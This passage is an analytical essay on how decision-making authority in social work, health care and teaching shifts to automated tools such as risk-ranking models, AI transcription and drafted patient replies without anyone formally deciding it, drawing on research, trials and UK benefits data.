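# How professional judgement passes to automated tools without a decision in health care, teaching and social work

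## What it means for judgement to move without a decision

Clinicians, teachers and social workers make decisions about particular people, such as whether a cough needs a scan, what grade an essay deserves or whether a child is safe at home. Law, policy and job descriptions make them responsible for those decisions. Many now use decision-support tools, which are software that gives the person responsible for deciding a score, flag, recommendation or draft. The official position is usually that the professional decides and the tool helps. This can be false in practice even while it remains the official position, and it can become false gradually, without anyone proposing the change.

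In a hypothetical case, a social worker visits an elderly man to find out what help he needs at home. She records the conversation with an AI transcription tool, which can produce a transcript, a summary or a draft assessment. She later opens a three-page draft that rates his needs as "moderate". She corrects the spelling of his daughter's name, deletes a mention of a fall that never happened, and signs the assessment. Her manager then approves the care package for moderate needs. It is unclear who decided that the man's needs were moderate.

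The assessor's signature suggests that she made the judgement, and she may have. She met the man and may have settled on "moderate" while walking back to the car, in which case the tool's draft only saved her some typing. Or she may have had no firm view until she read the draft, in which case a draft that said "high" would have got him a different care package. The signed assessment would look the same either way, because it doesn't record the tool's influence, meaning how much the final decision would change if the tool's output for the same case were different.

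### Two kinds of authority

Professional judgement is a trained person's assessment of a particular case where rules alone do not settle the answer. Discretion is the room that law and the employer leave a professional to choose between permitted answers. People often confuse the two, and Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, found that "discretion" has many aspects across law and other disciplines. But a professional can have discretion without using much judgement, or use judgement without having the discretion to act on it. A social worker with wide discretion over the level of need may exercise very little judgement in setting it. A nurse bound to a strict protocol may correctly judge that it does not fit the patient, yet have no room to depart from it.

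Authority divides in a similar way. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, as set out in law, policy or a job description. Actual authority is control over the outcome in practice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* to explain why people at the top of organisations control so much less than they are entitled to. They call the second kind "real" authority.

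Their model has a superior, who holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, who proposes one. Both try to find out what the candidate projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she does best to accept his proposal, because choosing blind could leave her with a much worse project and his interests overlap with hers at least partly. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, although the superior keeps formal authority throughout. To use invented numbers, if the superior informs herself in 90% of cases and the subordinate in 95%, he controls just under 10% of outcomes. If she informs herself in only 30%, he controls about two thirds.

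On this account, if the social worker is the superior and the software is the subordinate, rubber-stamping need not be laziness, since it is the sensible response of someone who has no time to check. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded superior who loses effective control and "involuntarily endorses" many poor projects, and they include urgency among the things that shift control to subordinates. A superior who waits for the subordinate's report before starting her own enquiries saves effort, but she may run out of time and have to accept what it contains. Their example is the outside member of a thesis jury, who usually has to accept the thesis if he waited for the document before getting involved.

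The professional's position is weaker than the superior's in one respect. In Aghion and Tirole's model the superior chooses how much to learn, but in a social work team much of that depends on the caseload. A manager who adds four families to everyone's list is making a decision about staffing and probably isn't thinking about software, yet E falls and control moves to the software.

The comparison fails in places. Unlike a human subordinate, software has no ambitions and does not work harder when it has more say. In place of a subordinate's interests, it has whatever objective the vendor and the buyer built in or configured. A more worrying difference is in how each responds to a lack of information. An uninformed subordinate in the model prefers to admit ignorance and recommend doing nothing, which is part of why it is safe to accept his proposals. A drafting tool will generally produce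 a fluent draft even when the recording did not contain enough to support one.

A transfer of actual authority from a professional to a tool is decided if a responsible person or body chose or approved it, and undecided if none did. Buying the software is not enough to make the transfer decided. The council that bought the transcription tool approved a way to save typing. If nobody there considered whether the draft should set the level of need, the council did not decide to transfer that judgement.

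### From the front desk to the system designer

Mismatches between formal and actual authority are much older than computers. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) summarises his theory and gives police officers, judges, social workers and teachers as examples. Rules are general, cases are particular and time is short, so front-line staff invent routines to cope, and in Lipsky's words these "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Legislators had not exactly decided on this, so authority had already drifted to staff before it began drifting to software.

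Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computerisation moves this discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the systems. Their best example is the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many applicants personally, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and had great leeway over who got what. When the office mechanised in the mid-1960s, the computers at first only stored data and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A template for the decision letter requires a fixed set of decisions, which in turn requires a fixed set of facts. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act laid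 down the assessment process in detail, formalising a change that had mostly happened already.

The discretion had moved to designers, lawyers and IT staff, who now chose how to define vague terms and how to turn the statute into a decision tree. Those choices applied to every student at once and could be wrong. An administrative court rejected the way the system's builders had translated the rules on travel expenses.

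Bovens and Zouridis were writing about large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and they said it remained to be seen whether teaching, nursing and policing would go the same way. Eighteen years later, in *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) still made no claim about social work or schools, though they thought some of the trends were visible there. They also reported research that complicates the original thesis. One Dutch study found that technology had hidden front-line discretion but had not really moved it, and another found that inspectors protected their leeway through strategic behaviour. Staff who enter the data can often influence the result.

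Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's theory that rigid rules push discretion towards whatever uncertainty the rules have failed to remove. Crozier studied a French industrial monopoly where the maintenance crews had unusual power because machines broke down unpredictably and only the crews could repair them. A social worker who chooses which facts to type into a risk tool may be in a similar position. The arrival of a tool is therefore weak evidence that authority has moved to it, and somebody has to check whether it has.

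### Change that leaves the rules alone

Political scientists call this kind of change "drift". Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses the term for changes in how a policy operates, or in its effects, that occur without significant change in the policy's structure. He was writing about American social programmes, most of which had survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Anyone who studied only the statutes, which looked stable, would have missed this loss of coverage.

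In *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) set out a typology of gradual institutional change. They complained in the introduction that scholars tend to understate such change by treating everything they observe as a minor adjustment. Managers can easily do the same. Suppose a council's policy has said for ten years that the social worker determines the level of need. Caseloads rise, the transcription tool arrives, and then an update adds a suggested level of need to the tool's summaries. Each step looks like a minor adjustment, and managers scrutinise it as one. The policy still correctly states who has formal authority, so nobody has reason to reopen it.

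Hacker's concept of drift does not fit perfectly, because he attributes drift mainly to shifts in the social context, such as the growth of new risks, whereas a software update comes from a supplier under a contract. "Function creep" may fit better. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), following earlier work, uses the term for a system's gradual expansion beyond its mandate without an explicit decision. Hacker's account is still useful because, although drift can be inadvertent, much of what he studied came from political actors who saw the gap opening and worked to stop anyone closing it. An employer who is saving staff hours similarly has some reason not to ask who is deciding. If a manager notices the transfer and keeps quiet, nobody has approved it, but it is hard to call it wholly undecided.

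Drift is also hard to prove. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) note that a concept built on inaction that is difficult to see sets a high bar for empirical work. The same caution applies to the most direct recent warning about such drift, *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a discussion paper for the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank. Henderson and Scrimgeour warn that decision-making authority could move in a way that "quietly migrates from humans to opaque AI systems". Officials would go from working out answers to reviewing recommendations, while agencies continued to say, accurately, that a human was in the loop. Henderson and Scrimgeour argue from other people's research that this is plausible, but they did not measure it in any agency, so their paper is best read as a hypothesis about where to look.

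### A transfer that somebody decided

In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, researchers tested AI-supported reading before any general move to it. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard practice of double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three published analyses.

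Among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Higher detection could still be misleading if the extra cancers were harmless and dangerous ones were being missed, so the investigators also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but the result met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin.

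Several things made this transfer explicit. The investigators set out in advance to test whether AI support could replace standard double reading without missing more cancers. Half the women had the old method for comparison, and the outcomes measured were ones that matter to patients. Double reading was still in use when the results came in, so a body responsible for screening could examine them and refuse the change. Refusal remained a real possibility for a while, because after the first 80,033 women the difference in detection (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) fell just short of statistical significance, and the investigators claimed in the interim report only that detection had not declined.

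None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, so a body that adopts the method now knowingly does so without that evidence. A decision about the programme also does not settle how each radiologist uses the software. A radiologist may rely on it more than anyone intended because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a tool flags or fails to flag instead of checking the other evidence.

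A decision does not require a trial. The PSA, New Zealand's largest trade union, says in *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt* that Parliament passed a law under urgency in 2026 that opened the way to automated decisions on welfare benefits. The union is an interested party and thinks the law reckless. If its description is right, a legislature openly chose to permit the transfer of judgement to automated tools, and voters know who is responsible.

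### Better, worse, and who chose

Decisions do not necessarily get worse when authority moves to a tool. The head of the old Dutch grants office once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave women smaller grants on the theory that they could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Women applying for grants plausibly benefited when officials lost control. A deliberate transfer can also make some decisions worse. In 1990 the Netherlands chose to move traffic offences into administrative law and bring in a central computer system at the same time. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a driver's fine on convincing proof that a road sign had been missing, but afterwards the law did not allow it.

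Whether the decisions are good is a separate question from whether anyone chose the transfer, can see it and can reverse it. The second question matters even to someone who cares only about results. When a transfer happens without a decision, nobody has set up a comparison, so the claim that the results are good is a guess, and the next software update could make it false without anyone noticing.

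Reversal can be very slow even when the starting point is clear. Dedyaev traced six American welfare systems, including MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud and which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan switched it on with one administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Six selected cases cannot show how common slow reversal is, and Michigan did decide to adopt MiDAS. Still, a transfer with no identifiable beginning seems likely to be harder to undo, because there is no decision to appeal against or repeal.

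Actual authority can pass to a tool in four main ways. Software may select the cases, so that a professional judges carefully but only among the people a ranking has put in front of her. It may write the record, so that she checks the software's answer against a document the software also produced. It may recommend an answer before she has formed her own. Or the organisation may make it harder to disagree with the tool, by requiring an extra form or a supervisor's signature, or by setting a target for speed. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this last obstacle, since it lets an informed superior overrule her subordinate without difficulty. If a professional knows that a recommendation is wrong but accepts it at ten to six because the override form takes twenty minutes, she has lost authority over the decision even though her judgement is intact.

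## Tools that choose which cases a professional sees

A professional can judge only the cases that reach her, and in many services software now largely determines which ones do. The software gives each incoming record, such as a referral letter, a benefit claim or a term's attendance data, a score or a flag, which puts the records in order. The service works down the list until it runs out of appointments or staff hours, and the professional then judges the cases above this cut-off.

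An organisation that works this way can truthfully claim that a human makes every decision only if it doesn't count leaving a case below the cut-off as a decision. A case below the cut-off scored lower than others in a month when there was no room for it, and nobody read the file and concluded that the person could wait. For that person, the effect may be the same as a refusal, although a refusal usually comes with a letter and the name of whoever made the decision.

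### Forty people in a thousand

Suppose a mental health service receives 1,000 referrals a month and its clinicians can assess 200. Software scores every referral and the service books the 200 highest. One month the supplier changes how much missed appointments count towards the score. The new list still has 200 names, but 40 people who would have seen a clinician under the old scoring have been replaced by 40 others.

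The clinicians' statistics barely change. They still assess 200 people and decide all of those cases themselves. Suppose they accept the software's suggested urgency in 60% of cases, both before and after the change. A manager who saw that agreement rate would conclude that they were exercising plenty of independent judgement, and for those 200 people she might well be right. But nobody can record an override for the 40 who dropped out, because no clinician opened their files. The tool's score alone determined whether a clinician would see them.

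The 40 newcomers may need the appointments more than the people they replace. If the clinical lead looked at who would drop out and approved the new weight, then someone decided to make the change. But it could just as easily arrive in a supplier's release notes as "improved calibration". People can also miss out without any change to the software. If two clinicians go on leave and the service can assess only 160 people, another 40 will not be assessed.

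### What a strict ranking does when places are scarce

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe a system that sorts people into ordered categories, by risk score or assessed need for example, and gives out a fixed number of places from the top. Everyone gets a place until the system reaches a category with more people than places left. Each person in that category has a chance equal to the number of places left divided by the number of people in it, and everyone in a lower category has no chance. Emergency triage, child protection and public schools often work roughly this way.

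Suppose the 1,000 referrals divide into 100 red, 300 amber and 600 green. With 200 places, every red patient gets one, however many people rank below them. Each amber patient has a 33% chance, and green patients have none. If the software then moves 20 green patients into red, the chance for each amber patient falls to 27%, although nothing about them has changed.

Scarcity also changes how groups compare. Suppose 500 of the patients live in the east of the city and 500 in the west, with 80 of the red patients in the east, 20 in the west, and the amber patients evenly split. With 200 places, 26% of eastern patients and 14% of western patients can expect one, so eastern patients are a little under twice as likely to get a place. With only 100 places, the figures are 16% and 4%, so eastern patients are four times as likely to get one, although the gap is still 12 percentage points. Moon and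 Guha show that under strict ranking this relative disparity can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. They assume no discrimination within any category, so the effect comes from the ranking and the budget alone. If need is more urgent in the east, the ranking is meant to favour it. But the budget cut has still roughly doubled the west's relative disadvantage, and whoever made the cut may have thought it was neutral.

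### Departing from the order in homelessness services

Homelessness services in North America increasingly use predictive risk scores to set priorities, according to Moon and Guha, but caseworkers can sometimes depart from the priority order when they think another household would benefit more. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) assume caseworkers can make only a limited number of these departures, because housing places are few and managers monitor exceptions. In their model, each place goes by default to the most vulnerable household. The caseworker sees how much more, if at all, another household would benefit, and either uses an override or saves it for later.

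A professional with a limited number of overrides should use one only when the gain today is at least what she could expect to gain by saving it. Suppose she has one override left and two allocations to make. The default rule gives the better result half the time, and when it doesn't, overriding it gains 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the override is then worth 5 points, so she should not use it today for a gain of 4. She follows a recommendation she thinks is wrong, and a manager who later counts overrides will take this for agreement.

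How often she should override depends on how the possible gains are distributed. She should hold back if most are modest but a few are enormous, as when an exception averts an imminent safety crisis, and override early if they are all fairly similar. Doubling every gain would not change how often she should override, because the value of waiting would double too.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with administrative records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They used decision trees to infer a baseline rule from the data and counted departures from it as overrides, which is a looser test than counting recorded decisions to overrule a tool. Departures towards a type of housing rose when recent exits had freed places in it and fell when it was congested. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could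 produce the calendar pattern, but if limited discretion explains it, a household's chance of an exception depends partly on the day it arrives.

### The Universal Credit trial

Unlike people seeking homelessness services, benefit claimants usually don't want to be selected for checks. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and its Targeted Case Review programme asks selected claimants for evidence that their claims are correct. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model to help choose those claimants, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

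DWP says the model only helps officials to prioritise. A spokesperson said that a member of staff would always make the decisions on "cases selected for targeted case review", and that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said that the trial would run under existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. These statements may all be accurate, but the promise about staff covers only what happens after a case is selected. It leaves open who decided which claimants must produce evidence.

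DWP gave a similarly narrow assurance to an MP who asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", but gave no referral figures, in its written answer of 22 October, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That statement is compatible with the trial if a flag leads to a review and an official then decides whether to suspect fraud.

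Officials already had automated help choosing cases before the trial. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, described a risk-based system that assessed every Universal Credit claim older than six months and suggested a sample for review, but they found it unclear how the system worked. Since some of the selection was already automated, the trial raises the questions of which automated filter DWP uses and who understands it.

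The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told IBTimes UK that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. It also objected that large-scale reviews put stress on people whose claims are correct, since only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Claimants will also find it hard to challenge their selection, because DWP says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. Public registers of AI systems may not provide the missing information. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that Canada's register systematically obscures the human discretion involved.

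IBTimes UK attributes the 21% to the Lab's own research. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same proportion for the three years to March 2025. Staff completed 1,149,940 reviews in that period and found 243,600 claims to be incorrect, including some where the claimant was getting too little. About four in five reviews therefore found nothing wrong. The period ended before the reported trial, so the department's figure does not measure the new model's accuracy.

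Reviewers found errors in 32% of the 24,180 reviews they completed in 2022–23, and in 20% of the 923,630 they completed in 2024–25. A service that adds staff and works further down a ranked list would probably see this rate fall, though inexperienced reviewers or a different mix of claims could also explain the drop.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, compares targeted reviews of benefit claims with DWP's annual check of randomly chosen cases. The targeted reviews found errors in 20% of cases in 2024–25, while the random check found them in 24%. These rates cannot settle whether the targeting works, because the two exercises look for different errors. DWP replied to the comparison that the random check counts errors as small as 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones.

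### Lessons from the older model

The evidence is better for the model that DWP has used since 2022 to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable loans for people waiting for their first payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to a caseworker, who approves or declines them. DWP compared it with a randomised control group and found it about three times better at identifying fraud risk. The control group also lets staff see how much fraud exists among requests the model would not have picked.

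The National Audit Office also reported that the model over-refers older claimants and non-UK nationals. This confirms much of the Lab's complaint, but DWP had the data to test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, so its analysis cannot show whether the claim about disability is true. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that caseworkers rejected referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, although the model referred non-UK nationals more. It also reports that referrals of claimants aged 35 and over were more frequent and less often correct, so older people faced extra scrutiny that was less likely to find anything. DWP has said it will retrain the model to reduce these disparities. Retraining will change which people the model flags, much as the changed weight did in the mental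 health service, but this time the public knows about the change and the reason for it.

### Flags in schools

Moon and Guha mention schools that use tools to select students for extra academic support so that they don't drop out. A school differs from a benefits office in that teachers see the unflagged students every day. A girl who scores just below the cut-off can still get help if her form tutor notices that she has stopped handing in homework. But the tutor may take the missing flag as reassurance and not follow up, which is a form of automation bias. To find out whether this happens, a school would have to compare how often staff refer unflagged students before and after the tool arrives, because data on how staff respond to flags wouldn't show it.

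Teachers used to judge an essay's quality and its authorship together, but AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether software wrote a text, separate the two judgements. Suppose a teacher has 120 essays, 20 of them written by a chatbot, and the detector flags 15 of those 20 along with 5 of the 100 honest ones. She reads and grades all 120 herself. If she asks about authorship only when an essay is flagged, she questions 20 students, five of whom did nothing wrong, though they can at least show her their drafts. The five unflagged chatbot essays pass as honest work, perhaps including one whose sudden change of style she would have questioned before she used the detector.

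### Why services use selection tools anyway

A service with 200 places for 1,000 people will leave 800 without one, whatever method it uses. If no score sets the order, it may depend on the date of arrival, the persistence of the referring doctor, or the mood of whoever opens the post. Unaided selection can be inconsistent and prejudiced, as it was in the old Dutch grants office. A fixed scoring rule gives the same record the same score every time. It can still be biased, but its biases are consistent enough to measure if the data exist.

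Tools that select cases can also bring help sooner. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) itself estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees.

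The returns from the advances model look smaller. The Department for Work and Pensions told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by referring about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Other controls prevented far more fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that this raises questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

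Scarcity makes some cut-off unavoidable, but people below it can still have a chance of a place. Moon and Guha also analyse weighted prioritisation, in which each category gets a fixed share of the places. If the mental health service reserved 20 of its 200 appointments for green patients chosen at random, each of the 600 would have a chance of about 3%. Twenty amber patients would lose their appointments, but the clinicians would regularly meet people whose scores would otherwise have been too low to get an appointment.

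## Tools that write notes, reports and replies

In British social work, AI transcription tools now write a growing share of the notes on appointments. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Some doctors open a patient's message and find that a tool has already drafted a reply.

Employers usually buy these tools to save administrative time, assuming that professionals make up their minds before they start writing. That is sometimes true, but many people work out what they think by writing it down. A social worker who has to choose between "manages the stairs" and "says he manages the stairs" must decide whether she believes her client. She may never consider this if the draft already contains one of those phrases.

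### From a conversation to a care package

Suppose the social worker in the earlier example asked the elderly man whether he could manage the stairs. He looked at his daughter, said nothing for six seconds and then answered, "Oh, I get up there."

The microphone picked up the pause and the words but not the look. The social worker may well have seen it, and was more likely to because she wasn't typing. In CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, says social workers told his team that they felt more present in meetings when they didn't have to take notes or look at a laptop. So the tool can help a professional notice more. But the recording misses anything she notices but doesn't say aloud. She can hardly say in front of the man that he seems to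 be hiding something, so for now the look exists only in the memories of the people in the room.

The transcript contains "Oh, I get up there". It probably omits the six seconds and may contain something else in their place. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains in Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that the language models in these tools "fill in gaps and infer content" when the sound is poor or the silences are long. This makes both plausible text and fabrication more likely. The social worker could catch an invented sentence if she read the transcript while she still remembered the visit. Later she would need the audio, which some tools delete within 30 days as standard.

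The software then condenses an hour of talk into a page. The summary might include "He manages the stairs", which reports his words fairly but leaves out any sign of doubt. Summaries can also add things that were never said. In one case that the Ada Lovelace Institute came across, an AI-generated summary wrongly stated that a person had expressed suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide). A social worker who knows the person will probably notice that error and delete it, but she is much less likely to notice that a hesitation is missing. Parker, an associate director at the Institute, thinks that low-level but persistent gender bias might also be harder to spot than plain inaccuracy. If the software tended to describe women's difficulties more mildly than men's, each summary could be defensible by itself, and only someone who compared many of them would see the pattern.

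An AI tool fills in the mobility box on a man's assessment form with "Independent on stairs. No support required." The man never mentioned support. The wording matters because social work records help to determine who is eligible for services and whose needs the welfare system recognises, as Joung, Nam and colleagues point out in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*. They gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks, and the social workers said that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. Four people are too few to show how often this happens, but a draft can evidently recover a need as well as omit one. In the man's case, the draft has already replaced his own words, and the social worker is the last person who has met him and can change the text. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence* lists altered voices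 in case records among the risks that social workers and employers identified.

Her manager reads "Independent on stairs", and so does whoever reviews the care package next year. Software that ranks cases may use it as data. Any of these readers might notice a contradiction in the file, but they can't tell that the note left out a pause.

Some records also end up in court. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the speaker said that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools. According to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), a social worker who gives evidence months after a meeting might struggle to recognise the AI's account of it, particularly if she didn't review the text at the time. If a parent says "I didn't say that" and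 the audio no longer exists, the judge has no authoritative recording to consult. Lefley adds that this helps dishonest litigants, who can dispute an accurate record knowing that nobody can check it against the audio.

Handwritten notes also leave out pauses. A tired social worker writing up a visit in the evening may put "manages stairs" from memory. Parker accepts that a transcription tool, used responsibly, might produce notes as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. But the social worker chose the words in her own notes, and she may be able to explain why she believed the man she visited.

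Whether judgement passes to the tool also depends on what the professional feeds into it. Parker found that some social workers use it to take notes between appointments. If the man's social worker sits in her car and says, "He told me he manages the stairs, but I don't believe him," she has already made a judgement and the tool only records it. But she could use the same tool to summarise her next visit before she has formed a view.

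### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The false report of suicidal thoughts comes from the Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The others included senior council managers and specialists in developing or evaluating transcription software.

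The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could save several hours a week, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law required.

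Social workers also described serious mistakes they had caught, including gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. Some spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the probability that the superior is informed varies greatly between social workers, although they all hold the same formal authority and take full responsibility for what they sign. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers also differed significantly in how reliable they thought the tools were and how they understood the "human in the loop".

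The interviews cannot show how often the tools go wrong. Social workers could describe only the errors they had noticed, and people who had avoided the tools were mostly outside the sample. It is also unclear whether the people who saved the most time checked the least. If so, some of the saving came from skipping work the job still requires. Parker says councils have no detailed information on how different tools compare for accuracy or bias. The report calls current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker attributes much of this to a shortage of resources, which pushes councils towards quick pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement.

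### The typist comparison

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has probably thought about these risks more than most buyers. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of the tool, Magic Notes, as "a Dictaphone and a typist", and that the council doesn't use it to analyse anything. Morgan made training compulsory but left use voluntary, and about 300 of the 1,100 trained staff use the tool regularly. Staff must edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the case system.

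But his own example of a supervision meeting doesn't fit the comparison well. A social worker and her supervisor talk for 60 minutes, and the tool then produces a list of actions. A typist types what someone dictated, but this software has to separate commitments from thinking aloud. Before the council had the tool, the two of them would stop when they agreed on an action and write it down. Some staff estimated that manual recording took 30 to 40% of the time in some complex meetings. Much of that time was surely wasted, but stopping to write also made them settle on the spot what they had agreed.

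The editing rule has a similar weakness, because a social worker can comply by correcting a name, as the assessor did in the elderly man's case. Line managers also check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look like the work of artificial intelligence. This should catch generic text, but rewriting a draft until it sounds human also makes the tool's influence harder to see.

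### The shorter conversation in Swindon

In a pilot in Swindon, the time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation shortened from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. Buyers of transcription tools hope for the first reduction, but the second needs explaining, because faster typing doesn't obviously shorten a conversation.

The conversations may have been shorter partly because nobody had to stop and write. But even if note-taking had used up 30 to 40% of the time, as Morgan's staff estimated for some of their meetings, removing all of it would cut 90 minutes to between 54 and 63, leaving a further 24 to 33 minutes of the reduction unexplained. This comparison is rough because the percentage comes from different meetings in a different council. The pilot cases may have been simpler, or the social workers may have spent less time repeating questions to get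 the wording right. They may also have cut the small talk, during which a man might mention that he has been sleeping in his armchair.

Together, the two figures imply that an assessment takes 2 hours instead of 5.5. Conversation made up 27% of the time before and 25% after, so the person being assessed gets a slightly smaller share of a much smaller total. Contact increases only if social workers spend the 3.5 hours they save on visits, to that person or to someone else. There is a good case for this, since Parker puts face-to-face contact at only around 20% of a social worker's week.

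Most of the social workers in the Ada study could decide how to use the time they saved. One team leader thought this could change if services set targets for higher caseloads or quicker appointments. Morgan said some other areas had already seen the freed time as an opportunity to give social workers more cases, which he had refused to do. If a council plans next year's staffing around 30-minute conversations, its social workers will have to work at that speed even if they think it is too fast. They will also know less about each person when they check the draft. To find out whether 30 minutes is enough, a council would have to compare the needs that social workers identify in short and long assessments of similar people, and count how many of those people soon need a different package.

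### Drafted replies to patients

In health care the draft may be only a few lines long. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor through an online portal that her ankles have swollen since she started new tablets. The tool drafts a polite, plausible reply that thanks her, explains that swelling is a common side effect and suggests that she raise her legs. A doctor who sends this reply also decides that the patient doesn't need an examination, perhaps without considering that question separately.

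In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, 4 of them faulty. The physicians sent between 35 and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If that range gives the rates for the four individual drafts, as seems likely, seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each one unedited. At least that many let the fault through, because a physician could also edit a draft without correcting the fault.

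Physicians may be less careful when no real patient is waiting. But more than one in five of these drafts was faulty, and if real drafts are faulty less often, clinicians will have less reason to stay alert.

However, in a New York study of audit logs, which record what users do on a computer system, 75 staff used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians send whatever the software produces.

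The two results are compatible because the simulation tested what physicians do with a faulty draft they have been asked to review, while the logs record how often staff choose to use a draft at all. Clinicians in a real clinic will discard drafts that look wrong or unhelpful, but a plausible mistake can still get through. A draft can also influence a reply without being used. A doctor might read in the draft that swelling is a common side effect, delete it and type the same reassurance in her own words, and the log would record the reply as hers. Edit distance (how much of the draft she changed) and reading time can give some indication of what happened, but neither shows what she was thinking.

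Editing burden, the work of turning a draft into something a clinician is willing to send, probably matters too. A 2026 Dartmouth analysis examined it. A heavy burden could plausibly lead a clinician to give up on the draft and write her own reply, which keeps the judgement with her. Or, with 30 messages still to answer, she might fix the worst sentence and leave the rest as it is before sending.

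### When help with wording becomes authorship

A professional who starts from a draft may still be the author of the opinion in it, and the Family Court had to consider when that stops being true in *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026 EWFC 306). The council had applied for care orders for three children. Their parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse, and the father wanted relatives abroad to look after the children. An independent social worker, who was an expert witness, submitted five assessments of the parents and the wider family, including updates. The Transparency Project notes that an expert's conclusions usually carry considerable weight compared with those of the council's own social workers.

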